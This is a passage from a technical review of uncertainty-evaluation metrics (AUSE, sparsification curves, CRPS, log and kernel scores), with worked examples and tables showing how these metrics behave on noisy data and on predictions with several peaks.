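If the absolute errors are uniform between 0 and 1, Q(p) is p. The integral of p(−ln p) is 1/4 and the mean error is 1/2, so the oracle area is 0.5. Laplace errors, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian ones, have exponentially distributed absolute values, so Q(p) is −ln(1 − p) in units of the mean. The integral is then 2 − π²/6. For a perfectly calibrated model with constant noise, the results are:

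| Distribution of the errors | Normalised oracle area | Expected AUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian | 0.430 | 0.570 |
| Laplace | 2 − π²/6 = 0.355 | π²/6 − 1 = 0.645 |

These are the values already given for a random order, and with constant noise no model can do better except by luck. In general, for given point predictions, the best order the inputs allow ranks cases by expected absolute error, because it gives the smallest weights to the cases with the largest expected errors. The AUSE of that order is a floor, much like the part of the expected CRPS that no model can reduce. Neither is known for real data.

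Experiments with artificial data, where the true distribution is known, agree with the calculation. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues generated 1,000 test points around a cosine curve with constant Gaussian noise. The true distribution had an AUSE of 0.592, which is consistent with the expected 0.570 because chance alone moves the value by about 0.02 with 1,000 points. They also tested a five-network ensemble and an energy-based model. The energy-based model learns a function f(x, y) of input x and outcome y, and gives each outcome a density proportional to exp(f(x, y)).

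| Test data | True distribution | Ensemble | Energy-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.571 |
| Noise that varies with the input | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.242 |
| Constant noise, with a gap in the training data | 0.545 | 0.602 | 1.389 |

On the first data set, the energy-based model has a lower AUSE than the true distribution, although its log score is worse. In the second data set, the standard deviation of the noise varies between 0 and 0.4 along the curve, so points can be ranked by their uncertainty. The best achievable AUSE is then much lower, but the integral still gives about 0.21 for this pattern of noise.

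Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues expect perfectly constant noise to be rare in practice. But the first two rows also matter for reading published values, because an AUSE of 0.23 can be the best possible result on one data set and could be poor on another with more uneven noise.

### Gaps, small test sets and noisy images

For the third data set, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues left out all training inputs between 0.35 and 0.65 and tested on the full range from 0 to 1. Both models failed in the gap, and plots of their predicted distributions looked much alike. Their calibration errors (0.015 and 0.030) and log scores (36.4 and 31.2) were also of similar size, and far worse than the true distribution's. But the AUSE was 0.60 for the ensemble and 1.39 for the energy-based model. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues therefore doubt that the AUSE is stable under small changes to a model.

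A large jump is not surprising in itself, because nearly a third of the test inputs lie in the gap and they have most of the error. If their stated uncertainty drops from slightly above that of the other inputs to slightly below it, the whole group goes from being removed first to being removed last.

The comparison is also flawed because it used the predicted variance as the ensemble's uncertainty but the raw value of f as the energy-based model's. Normalisation removes any function of x added to f, so such an addition leaves every predicted distribution unchanged, but it can completely change the order of the cases. The value of 1.39 may therefore reflect this choice of scalar uncertainty more than the model's distributions.

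The ensemble's AUSE of 0.60 is not comparable to the true distribution's 0.545, because the two have different errors to rank. The true distribution's noise is constant, so it has no unusually large errors to find, and any order would give about the same AUSE. The ensemble's errors are concentrated in the gap, and a random order of them would score roughly 0.8, so 0.60 is a modest improvement. The closeness of the two scores therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the ensemble finds the unfamiliar inputs almost as well as the true distribution does.

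The same study measured how many test cases each measure needs, using the data with varying noise and test sets of 8 to 65,536 cases. All the measures stabilized by about 1,000 cases, and their averages over repeated draws showed no meaningful bias above 64 cases. Calibration error was the most stable, followed by the AUSE and then the log score. These results come from one simple data set with smooth noise, and a few extreme errors can make the AUSE much less stable. Tolloso and colleagues excluded 13 to 16 of 5,000 high-energy arrangements from each test because a single one could dominate the whole set's AUSE.

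Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against using Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and absolute error, a common alternative to the AUSE, because it was close to zero on all their data. That result is suspicious because, on the data with varying noise, ranking the errors by the true standard deviations gave an AUSE as low as 0.23. The rank correlation between those standard deviations and the absolute errors should therefore be clearly positive. They may have used signed errors instead of absolute ones, which would produce values near zero, but this is only a guess. The AUSE still has the advantage of giving more weight to large errors, but these correlations are weak evidence against Spearman's measure.

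Their last test used real images from a stereo camera. A network estimated disparity, the horizontal shift of each point between the left and right images, and they added increasing noise to both.

| Noise added | Mean error (pixels) | Share of errors above 1 pixel | AUSE | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 9% | 0.159 | 0.266 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 11% | 0.161 | 0.263 |
| 0.2 | 1.85 | 16% | 0.128 | 0.246 |
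| 0.3 | 2.81 | 23% | 0.113 | 0.221 |
| 0.4 | 4.01 | 30% | 0.103 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 37% | 0.099 | 0.169 |

The mean error grew more than fivefold while the AUSE improved by more than a third. According to the paper, the AUSE improved because the training loss lets the network detect the effect of the noise. The improvement also depends on normalisation. Multiplying each AUSE by the corresponding mean error gives 0.16 pixels without noise and 0.54 pixels with the most noise, so the unnormalised AUSE got worse. A model's normalised AUSE can therefore fall while the model becomes much less useful.

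Calibration also improved, so this isn't simply a case of AUSE falling while the scale of the uncertainty got worse. The loss tends to produce distributions that are too wide, and their widths may have matched the larger errors better.

### A reference curve that depends on the stated uncertainty

Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, argues that the oracle is the wrong standard for uncertainties that are meant to be standard deviations. A large error should come with a large uncertainty, but a small error can come with either a large or a small one. If a model correctly states a standard deviation of 1 m and the errors are Gaussian, about 8% of them will be smaller than 0.1 m. Comparison with the oracle penalizes the model for not marking these predictions as certain. For a model's standard deviations to match the oracle naturally, every error would have to equal its stated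 standard deviation in size, which is a very implausible kind of noise.

Pernot also objects that the oracle curve is calculated from the errors alone, so comparing a model with it can never test the scale of its uncertainty. The proposed replacement is a curve simulated from the stated uncertainties:

1. For each case, draw an artificial error from a distribution with mean zero and the stated standard deviation.
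2. Remove the cases in order of stated uncertainty and record the root-mean-square of the artificial errors that remain.
3. Repeat this several hundred times. The average is the reference curve, and the middle 95% of the simulated curves form a band around it.

The sparsification curve of the real errors should lie within the band. If it lies below it, the stated uncertainties are too large, and if it lies above it, they are too small. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten makes the reference curve ten times higher and leaves the real curve where it was, so the change in scale is now clearly visible.

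This works only if nobody divides the curves by their starting values, since that would remove the scale again. Pernot recommends the root-mean-square error because its reference curve depends only on the stated standard deviations. With mean absolute errors, the curve would also depend on whether the artificial errors are Gaussian. Even with the root-mean-square error, the band is wider for distributions with heavy tails.

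To summarise the comparison, Pernot adds up the absolute gaps between the real curve and the reference curve at 100 points, from 0 to 99% removed. The simulations provide a limit that correct uncertainties would exceed only 5% of the time. One example uses 2,040 predictions by a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, for the diffusion of impurities in materials:

| Version of the uncertainties | Distance from the reference | Limit |
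|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Recalibrated by Palmer and colleagues | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Original, divided by √2 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The original uncertainties were too large by a factor of about √2 on average. The published recalibration corrected the average but left deviations among the smaller uncertainties. Dividing all the original uncertainties by √2 instead produced the only version that passed the test. The first and third rows would have the same AUSE, although the first fails the test by a wide margin and the third passes. Pernot notes that this fix wouldn't have worked on the other data sets in the paper.

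A curve that crosses the simulated reference's band in several places doesn't show clearly whether the uncertainties are too large or too small overall, so Pernot recommends also dividing each error by its stated standard deviation and testing whether the results have a variance of about 1. In a follow-up, *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023), Pernot doubled the correct uncertainties in an artificial data set. The variance fell to 0.26, close to the expected 0.25, and comparison with the reference curve also revealed the error. Sparsification curves are no use with any reference if a model states the same uncertainty for every case.

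Pernot's criticism applies mainly to reading the AUSE as a distance from perfection. It matters less when comparing two uncertainty estimates for the same predictions. Both estimates then have the same oracle curve, which cancels out of the difference, so the comparison depends only on which estimate leaves smaller errors after the most uncertain predictions are removed.

### When the order is all that matters

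Some users don't need the uncertainty to have the right scale. If an engineer can check only 100 of 1,000 predictions by hand, the best choice is the 100 with the largest expected errors, and multiplying every expected error by 10 wouldn't change which 100 those are. Pernot accepts this use and describes a falling sparsification curve as essential for detecting unreliable predictions and for active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which new data to collect.

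Tolloso and colleagues tested active learning. They used each ensemble to choose 500 new high-energy arrangements from a pool of 2,500, added their accurate energies to the training data and continued training. Choosing by uncertainty beat choosing at random by 2.3 to 2.5 meV per atom for the pretrained ensembles and by 0.8 to 1.6 for the others. The pretrained ensembles had better ranking but worse calibration at high energies, so in this test ranking was a better guide than calibration to how useful the uncertainty would be. The test covered only one round of selection, and the two kinds of ensemble also differed in accuracy.

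The argument covers decisions about a fixed number or share of cases. It doesn't cover a rule such as "discard every pixel with a standard deviation above 0.5 m", because an error in scale changes how many pixels the rule removes. It also fails when another calculation uses the uncertainty's numerical value. Xu and de Croon's drone combines the network's estimate with measurements from a motion sensor and weights the estimate according to its stated variance, so a variance ten times too small would give the estimate too much weight. They included a factor for adjusting the variances by hand, but found that the system wasn't very sensitive to its exact value.

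The size of the uncertainty matters most for flood warnings. A forecaster can learn from the ranking of days by uncertainty that tomorrow's prediction is among the least reliable of the year. But to decide whether the river might overtop a levee, the forecaster must estimate how much higher than predicted the water could rise. On the record days in Gallant and Wilson's test, the ensemble's spread understated the typical error by a factor of 18.

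## What does the CRPS miss when a prediction has several peaks?

A prediction with two separate peaks implies that the outcome won't fall in the gap between them, but the CRPS hardly tests this. Suppose a model puts half its probability at −a and half at +a, so that F is 0.5 in between. For any outcome from −a to +a, F and the step function differ by 0.5 over a length of 2a, so the CRPS is 0.5² × 2a = a/2.

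Suppose the model gives the pixel on the chair's edge equal probabilities of showing the chair at 2 m and the wall at 6 m. The prediction's CRPS is 1 m if the true distance is 2 m, and also 1 m if the true distance is 4 m, in the empty air where the model put no probability. The scores are equal because the average distance from a draw from the prediction to the outcome is 2 m in both cases.

If the peaks have some width, an outcome in the empty middle even scores slightly better than one at the centre of a peak. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m for each peak, the CRPS is 1.01 m for an outcome of 2 m and 0.97 m for an outcome of 4 m. When the outcome y increases slightly, it moves away from the fraction F(y) of draws below it and towards the fraction 1 − F(y) above it, so the CRPS changes at the rate F(y) − (1 − F(y)) = 2F(y) − 1. This rate is negative below the median and positive above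 it, so the median always has the best score, even if the model gave it a density of zero.

### Du's example and the case for local scores

Du uses this property to construct a comparison in which the CRPS seems to choose the wrong forecast. Forecasts A and B have the same two-peaked shape, but A's centre is at 0 and B's is at 1, so each has a peak in the other's gap. To put numbers on this, let A's peaks be at −1 and 1 and B's at 0 and 2, each a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. For an outcome of 0, the results are:

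| Forecast | Density at the outcome | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, peaks at −1 and 1 | 0.000007 | 0.444 | 11.8 |
| B, peaks at 0 and 2 | 0.997 | 0.523 | 0.003 |

B gave the outcome more than 100,000 times the density that A did, but A has the better CRPS. In Du's version, A has a better CRPS than B for all outcomes between −0.5 and 0.5. A gets its best score when the outcome is 0, even though it assigns almost no density there.

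Du calls a score "implausible" if a forecast can score worse than another even when its density at the outcome is higher by an arbitrarily large factor. The CRPS, the energy score and the spherical score are implausible. The log score is not, because it depends only on the density at the outcome. Du calls such scores local and cites earlier proofs that the log score is essentially the only smooth, proper local score for continuous outcomes.

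The same effect can mislead someone who tunes a model using the CRPS. Suppose all outcomes lie very close to 0, and the model can only shift a fixed two-peaked distribution left or right. Minimising the CRPS centres the distribution on 0, with both peaks away from the outcomes, whereas minimising the log score puts a peak on them. This is consistent with strict propriety, because no shift produces the true distribution.

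Du also disputes the common claim that the CRPS rewards probability near the outcome. The claim goes back to a 1970 proof by Staël von Holstein that used a restrictive definition of distance. If probability moves further from the outcome on the same side, the CRPS always gets worse, because F moves away from the step function at every value the probability passes. This isn't guaranteed when a comparison involves both sides of the outcome. B has half its probability at the outcome and A has almost none nearby, but B's other half is twice as far away as A's peaks.

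Another argument for the log score is that a change of variable doesn't affect which forecast scores better. Wind power is proportional to the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other. Du compares two forecasts, each with two peaks, and finds that for wind speeds between about 11.5 and 11.9, one has the better CRPS when it is calculated from speed and the other when it is calculated from power. The CRPS ranking can change because cubing the speed changes the relative distances. Cubing also changes the densities, but by the same factor for both forecasts at the outcome, so the difference between their log scores stays the same.

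The difference between two models' log scores is also easier to interpret. *Inferring ocean transport statistics with probabilistic neural networks* (2023) points out that a single log score means little for a continuous outcome because it depends on the unit. The difference doesn't depend on the unit. If it is one bit (0.69 with natural logarithms), the better model typically gave the outcomes twice the density.

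### The average cost of filling the gap

Single outcomes can make a score look worse than it is, so averages matter more. Suppose the outcome really is −a or +a with equal probability. The correct forecast then has an expected CRPS of 0.5a. Some alternatives are:

| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Probability within 0.1a of either peak |
|---|---|---|
| The two correct peaks | 0.500a | 100% |
| Best uniform distribution, from −1.73a to 1.73a | 0.577a | 12% |
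| Best single Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1.20a | 0.595a | 9% |
| A single value in the middle | 1.000a | 0% |
| All the probability on one of the peaks | 1.000a | 100% |

A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of A(a, σ²) − σ/√π, where A is the function from the mixture formula. Its derivative with respect to σ is 2φ(a/σ) − 1/√π, which is zero when σ is 1.20a, and this gives the best Gaussian. A uniform distribution from −h to h that includes both peaks has an expected CRPS of a²/(2h) + h/6, which is lowest when h is √3 times a.

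The best Gaussian and the best uniform distribution both put about nine-tenths of their probability on values that never occur, but their expected CRPS is only 19% and 15% higher than that of the correct forecast. For the edge pixel, the expected CRPS is 1.19 m for the Gaussian and 1.15 m for the uniform, compared with 1 m for the correct forecast. A user learns little from either distribution about whether the surface is the chair or the wall.

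Making the true peaks narrower barely changes these CRPS differences, but the difference in log score grows without limit. If each peak has a standard deviation of 0.05a, as in the edge pixel's mixture, the best Gaussian's expected log score is worse than the true mixture's by about 2.3, which corresponds to giving the outcome a tenth of the density that the true mixture gives it. If the peaks are ten times narrower, the difference doubles to 4.6.

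### The average cost of leaving out a peak

A model can also miss a peak completely. Suppose the true distribution has a narrow peak of weight w at a distance d from a narrow main peak, and the model puts all its probability on the main peak. F and the true distribution function then differ by w over the distance d and are equal everywhere else. By the identity for the expected score, the missing peak therefore adds:

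w² × d

The part that no model can avoid is w(1 − w)d, so the total is wd. For a shift of 20 pixels between two images in most cases and 80 pixels in the rest, this gives:

| True probabilities | CRPS of the correct forecast (pixels) | CRPS without the smaller peak (pixels) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at 20 pixels, 30% at 80 | 12.6 | 18.0 | 43% |
| 95% at 20 pixels, 5% at 80 | 2.85 | 3.00 | 5% |

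Because the weight is squared, leaving out a small peak raises the average CRPS very little. Leaving out a peak with one sixth the weight of another, at the same distance, raises it by only 1/36 as much. If someone tests the correct forecast and the one-peak forecast on the same cases, the average difference in CRPS reaches twice its standard error only after about 300 cases for a 5% peak and 1,600 for a 1% peak. These numbers don't depend on the distance between the peaks, because a larger distance increases the average difference and its random variation by the same factor.

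A missing second peak is even harder to detect in real comparisons, because CRPS is averaged over the whole image. If one pixel in 50 has a second peak of this kind, omitting all of these peaks raises the mean CRPS by 0.003 pixels. A tiny gain in accuracy on the other pixels would offset this increase.

By contrast, leaving out the 5% peak raises the expected log score from 1.6 to 91 if both peaks are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. Nearly all of the increase comes from the outcomes at 80 pixels, each of which adds about 1,800 before averaging. If the predicted density there is exactly zero, the score is infinite.

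For a Gaussian prediction, the log score's penalty grows with the square of the error, while the CRPS grows only linearly. *MVG-CRPS* (2024) describes the log score's growth as exponential, which is incorrect for a Gaussian. The paper values the CRPS for being less sensitive to outliers. This lower sensitivity comes from the linear growth, which also makes the CRPS weak at detecting missing peaks, because an outcome from a missing peak is, like an outlier, far from where the model put its probability.

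### Arguments for using the CRPS anyway

The CRPS is strictly proper however many peaks there are, so with enough data the correct forecast gets the best score. It also strongly penalises a model that collapses onto a single value. In the example with two equal peaks, predicting a single value doubles the CRPS, whether that value is midway between the peaks or on one of them.

In many applications, it also matters how far a prediction is from the true value. A robot that needs 3 m of free space can use the probability that the surface is closer than 3 m, which is the value of F at 3 m, and needs nothing else from the prediction. The CRPS averages the quality of such probabilities over all thresholds. For these decisions, it matters little how much density a model that puts a surface at 5.9 m gives to exactly 6.0 m.

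In *Forecasting under model uncertainty*, Koki, Meligkotsidou and Vrontos (2018) cite multiple peaks as a reason to use the CRPS. They predicted the volatility of financial returns with a model that switches between two hidden states, so its predictive distributions have several peaks. They argue that scores that ignore how far the predicted values are from the outcome are unsuitable for such distributions, and that the log score penalizes a forecast too heavily when an event it gave low probability occurs. Du's example shows that having several peaks isn't itself a good reason to choose the CRPS. A better reason would be that an investor loses more from a larger error in predicted volatility, however many peaks the distribution has.

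Du and Machete also defend the log score's harsh penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, because such a forecast rules out a possible event. Du compares this to an insurer giving away free cover, and recommends replacing zeros with small probabilities. In the example with the 5% peak, spreading 1% of the one-peak model's probability evenly from 0 to 100 pixels lowers its expected log score from 91 to 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the correct forecast. The penalty therefore depends heavily on the exact probabilities a model gives to values it rates as very unlikely.

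Which score is better depends partly on how much harm would result from overlooking an unlikely event. Machete, for example, recommends the log score for seasonal forecasts of drought in the UK, because water companies may not restrict use in time if a forecast understates the probability. Du adds that someone who can specify the loss from each error should score forecasts by that loss and doesn't need a general-purpose score.

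### A protocol for problems with several answers

Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent case for using the CRPS when a prediction has several peaks. Their particle physics paper, *Pointwise Metrics Mislead*, studies inverse problems, in which a model must infer a cause from its measured effects and several causes may fit the same measurements. Models are usually ranked by the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of their point predictions. They object to this because a model can lower its RMSE by averaging across the peaks.

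Averaging also distorts results across the whole data set. The variance of the true values equals the variance of the predicted means plus the average variance within the correct predictive distributions. A histogram of the means is therefore too narrow whenever those distributions have any spread, and more data doesn't fix this. Physicists often care more about the histogram, which they call a spectrum, than about any single prediction, because its shape and tails can reveal a particle's mass or the existence of a new particle.

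Baattrup and colleagues propose three checks:

1. The mean CRPS tests the individual predictive distributions.
2. A spectrum check takes one random draw from each predictive distribution and compares the histogram of the draws with the histogram of the true values. It squares the difference in each bin, divides it by the true count and adds up the results.
3. A coverage check tests calibration with prediction sets. Unlike a single interval, a set can consist of several pieces, so it can leave out the gap between two peaks.

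They tested these checks on an artificial problem in which the model sees x = z² + noise and has to recover z. The true z is uniform between −5 and 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so for most values of x the answer is about +√x or −√x with equal probability. Four networks trained on 50,000 examples gave these results on 10,000 test cases:

| Model | RMSE | CRPS | Spectrum check (about 49 is good) |
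|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 2.877 | 2.487 | 434,000 |
| One Gaussian | 4.049 | 1.509 | 5,400 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 4.062 | 1.286 | 61 |
| Normalizing flow | 4.091 | 1.285 | 53 |
| Mean of the flow's draws | 2.879 | 2.486 | 182,000 |

A normalizing flow is a network that turns Gaussian noise into samples from a more complicated distribution and can calculate the density of each sample.

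The CRPS values closely match the two-peak calculation. The distance from zero to each peak averages 2.5 here, so the expected scores are 1.25 for two correct, very narrow peaks, 2.5 for a single value, and 1.51 for a Gaussian with the same variance as the two peaks, which is what training on the log score produces. The CRPS ranks all the models sensibly, but the single Gaussian is only 17% worse than the mixture on the CRPS, while it is almost 90 times worse on the spectrum check.

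The coverage check did not reveal the single Gaussian's fault, because its coverage over the whole test set was the closest to the stated probabilities. Its prediction sets contained the true value too often for small x and too rarely for large x, but these errors cancelled out in the average. The fault was visible only in the size of the sets. The single Gaussian's 90% sets covered more than half of the range from −5 to 5, while the sets from the mixture and the flow were a few times smaller and consisted of two separate intervals.

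A model that can represent two peaks may not learn them. With the usual random starting values, the mixture network often ended up with a single peak. Baattrup and colleagues prevented this by starting the network's two means at −1 and +1, which requires knowing roughly where the peaks should be.

Their other test used about 950,000 simulated collisions that each produce a top quark and its antiparticle. Two neutrinos escape undetected, so several explanations fit the same measurements. For one angle with a strongly two-peaked distribution, they found:

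| Method | RMSE (radians) | CRPS (radians) | Spectrum check (about 99 is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic solution, one answer per collision | 1.740 | 1.036 | 462 |
| Transformer, single prediction | 1.506 | 0.943 | 14,901 |
| Discrete flow | 1.780 | 0.552 | 262 |
| Continuous flow | 1.816 | 0.566 | 224 |
| Mean of the discrete flow's draws | 1.264 | 0.870 | 31,950 |

The transformer is trained to minimise squared error. One of the two flows turns noise into samples through a fixed series of steps, and the other does so through a continuous motion.

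Baattrup and colleagues emphasise that the transformer beats the flows on RMSE but loses to them on the CRPS. This reversal depends on the point prediction chosen for the flow. The flows' RMSE values appear to come from single random draws, which are poorly suited to minimising squared error. With the mean of the draws as the point prediction, the discrete flow beats the transformer on RMSE too. The transformer was trained to predict the particles' momenta, and the angle calculated from average momenta is not the average angle. The flow's mean also has the worst spectrum in the table, which supports the paper's argument that predictions with a low RMSE can have a badly distorted histogram.

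The target values for the spectrum check are only approximate because the paper's calculation treats the histogram of true values as fixed, when it also varies randomly. A perfect model's expected result can be up to about twice the stated target, depending on how well the inputs determine the true values. The flows' results of 262 and 224 may therefore be closer to ideal than they look, while the transformer's 14,901 is clearly bad.

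The two flows had almost the same CRPS, but the average gap between stated and actual coverage was 0.024 for the discrete flow and 0.089 for the continuous one. Baattrup and colleagues conclude that the discrete flow's uncertainty is more trustworthy. This result is hard to interpret because they used conformal prediction, which sets the size of the prediction sets using 1,000 held-out cases. Applied correctly, it gives nearly the right coverage for any model. The continuous flow's poor coverage may come from its approximate density calculation, which they mention as a possible cause. Sets of highest predicted density, which they list as an alternative, would test a model's own probabilities better because they don't use this adjustment.

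### Which other measures detect a missing peak?

Some alternatives keep the form of the CRPS but change how they measure distance. Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models*, describe a family of scores that includes both the energy score and a Gaussian-kernel score. The latter replaces the distance between two values with a similarity, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/γ²), which is 1 for identical values and close to 0 for values several times γ apart:

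Kernel score = ½ + ½ E k(X, X′) − E k(X, y)

With two equal, narrow peaks and a small γ, this score is 0.25 for an outcome on a peak and 0.75 for one in the middle of the gap, a difference the CRPS misses. The score is strictly proper and can be computed from samples alone, or exactly for Gaussian mixtures. However, the user must choose γ. If γ is much larger than the distance between the peaks, the score can't separate them well, and if γ is very small, a near miss scores about as badly as a distant one.

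The kernel score doesn't solve the problem of small missing peaks. Leaving out a narrow, well-separated peak of weight w costs w², so a 5% peak still adds only about 5% to the expected score. The next table compares the measures on both faults, using peaks at 20 and 80 pixels with a standard deviation of 1 pixel each:

| Measure | 95% and 5% peaks, correct | 5% peak left out | Two equal peaks, correct | Replaced by one wide Gaussian |
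|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS (pixels) | 3.36 | 3.51 | 15.3 | 17.9 |
| Kernel score, γ = 5 pixels | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Log score | 1.62 | 91.4 | 2.11 | 4.85 |
| Outcomes outside the 99% set | 1% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Total length of the 99% set (pixels) | 8.8 | 5.2 | 10.3 | 186 |

The log score detects both faults, and Marcotte and colleagues cite a classical result that makes it the best score for telling a wrong distribution from the true one. But it needs a density, which many models don't provide. Ziel and Berk note that the score can still be approximated. With samples, this usually means smoothing them into a density. The amount of smoothing affects the result, because too much can fill the gap between two peaks and too little can leave outcomes with almost no density.

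Measuring coverage at a high level, such as 99%, is a simple way to find small missing peaks. If a model always leaves out a peak that holds 5% of the probability, about 60 of 1,000 outcomes fall outside its 99% sets instead of 10. A spread that is too narrow can have the same effect, so it helps to check whether the missed outcomes cluster far from the prediction. A prediction that wrongly fills the gap between two peaks can be detected from the length of its sets, but not from coverage alone. Both measures can hide faults that affect only a few cases, unless they are calculated separately for cases likely to have two peaks, such as pixels at object edges.

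The spectrum check takes little extra work once a model can produce samples, although drawing them for both flows in the physics test took an estimated 30 hours on one graphics processor. The check uses only the pooled results, so a model that puts all its probability on one of two equal peaks, chosen at random for each case, would pass because its overall histogram is right. Its CRPS, however, would be twice that of the correct forecast.

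*From Samples to Scenarios* (2025) evaluates models that output a small set of possible futures, each with a probability. It combines a version of the CRPS with a measure called distortion, which depends only on the distance between the outcome and the nearest scenario. The multi-hypothesis flow network was tested in a similar way, using the true flow to select the best of eight candidates. Leaving out the narrow 5% peak at 80 pixels raises the average distortion from almost 0 to 3 pixels, an increase of wd, whereas the CRPS increases by only w²d. But distortion ignores the probabilities, so a model can improve it by adding scenarios across the whole range, including the gap. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of scenarios from every model and another score for their probabilities.

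## What does the AUSE miss when a prediction has several peaks?

The AUSE does not show whether a prediction has several peaks, because it is calculated from only an error and a scalar uncertainty for each case. *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), for example, calculates it from one estimated depth and one variance per pixel. Replacing every predictive distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance would leave that AUSE unchanged, even if the original distributions had two peaks and the Gaussians put most of their probability between those peaks.

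The reverse also happens. A single set of distributions can get very different AUSE values, depending on which numbers the user takes from them.

### Four cases and a perfect model

Suppose there are four cases, each with two equally likely outcomes: −1 or 1 in the first, −2 or 2 in the second, −3 or 3 in the third and −4 or 4 in the fourth. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has the best possible expected CRPS. Its standard deviations are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

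If the model reports the mean, its point prediction is 0 in every case, so the absolute errors are 1, 2, 3 and 4 regardless of the outcomes. The standard deviations rank these errors perfectly, so the AUSE is 0.

If the model reports one of the peaks, each prediction is either exactly right or wrong by the whole distance between the peaks. Suppose it picks the wrong peak in the first and third cases. The errors are 2, 0, 6 and 0, and removing the most uncertain cases first gives:

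| Cases left | Errors left, by uncertainty | Mean | Errors left, oracle | Mean | Sparsification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 0, 6, 0 | 2 | 2, 0, 6, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 6 | 2.67 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The area is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, and dividing by the mean error of 2 gives a normalised AUSE of 0.625. The CRPS for each case is half the distance from the centre to a peak, so the four scores are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Their mean is 1.25 whichever point prediction the model reports. (It equals the unnormalised AUSE only by coincidence.)

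With so few cases, the AUSE depends heavily on which cases the model picks the wrong peak in. Across the 15 equally likely patterns with at least one miss, the normalised AUSE ranges from 0 to 1.83 and averages 0.43. It is highest when the model picks the wrong peak only in the first case, where its uncertainty is lowest.

A larger test set makes the AUSE more stable but doesn't bring it to zero. If every case has two equally likely, very narrow peaks the same distance apart, a perfect model that reports one of the peaks is exactly right half the time. It can't predict which half, so its expected AUSE is ln 2, or about 0.69.

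The mean gets a perfect AUSE here because it is always wrong by a predictable amount, not because it is more accurate on average. If two values are equally likely, predicting either one gives the same expected absolute error as predicting any point between them, but only a prediction of one of the two values can be exactly right.

The choice of scalar uncertainty matters as well. Entropy is the same in all four cases, since each has two equally likely values, so sorting by entropy leaves every case tied. Averaging over the possible orders of the tied cases gives:

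| Point prediction | Scalar uncertainty | Normalised AUSE | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Standard deviation | 0 | 1.25 |
| Mean | Entropy | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| A peak, wrong in cases 1 and 3 | Standard deviation | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| A peak, wrong in cases 1 and 3 | Entropy | 0.67 | 1.25 |

### A near-perfect AUSE for the empty middle

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found the same problem with trained networks. They added a data set with two peaks to the three artificial ones already described. For an input x between 0 and 1, the outcome lies near 0.5 + cos(2πx) or 0.5 − cos(2πx), with equal probability and Gaussian noise of 0.05. The two curves cross twice and are at most 2 apart.

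The five-network ensemble, reduced to a single Gaussian, predicted a value near 0.5 for every input, in the empty space between the curves. The energy-based model captured both curves.

| Model | AUSE | Calibration error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble reduced to one Gaussian | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.81 |
| Energy-based model | 0.58 | 0.002 | −0.65 |

The ensemble has an almost perfect AUSE for the same reason that the mean did in the four cases. Its error and standard deviation are both close to half the distance between the curves, so they rise and fall together. A Gaussian with the right mean and variance would have an expected log score of about 0.78. The ensemble's 0.81 is therefore nearly as good as a single Gaussian can get on these data, and its poor log score comes almost entirely from having only one peak.

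The study didn't calculate the CRPS, but it can be estimated from the formula that generates the data. The true, two-peaked distribution has an expected CRPS of about 0.33, and the best-matching Gaussian about 0.39. The CRPS would therefore rank the two-peaked distribution first, though by a smaller margin than the log score, as is usual when a forecast puts probability in the gap between peaks.

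This table does not show that two-peaked distributions rank errors badly, because the two models used different uncertainty measures and point predictions. As in the rest of the study, the uncertainty was the variance for the ensemble and the raw value of the learned function for the energy-based model. The point prediction was the mean for the ensemble and the highest peak for the energy-based model. According to Kristoffersson Lind (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Adaptable and Reliable Robotic Vision*, different authors ran the two models, which may be why the conventions differ.

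The true two-peaked distribution has the same mean and variance as the best-matching Gaussian. So if the energy-based model's AUSE had been computed from the mean and variance of its learned distribution, it could have been about as low as the ensemble's, without any change to that distribution.

Even with the highest peak as the point prediction, an AUSE below 0.58 is possible. Sorting by the distance between the curves would give an expected AUSE of about 0.33, and a random order would give about 0.76. The raw value of the learned function is a poor measure of that distance because both peaks of the true distribution have the same height at nearly every input, however far apart they are. Even a perfectly learned density would therefore rank most cases almost at random.

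Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues use two driving situations to argue that the better model depends on the task. In the first, a car heading for a wall must steer left or right, and averaging the two causes a crash. They therefore prefer the energy-based model and the measures that favour it. In the second, a car is following a road in poor visibility, and they prefer the ensemble because going straight and reporting high uncertainty is probably the best response. This second situation supports reporting a mean and a variance, but a two-peaked distribution also has both.

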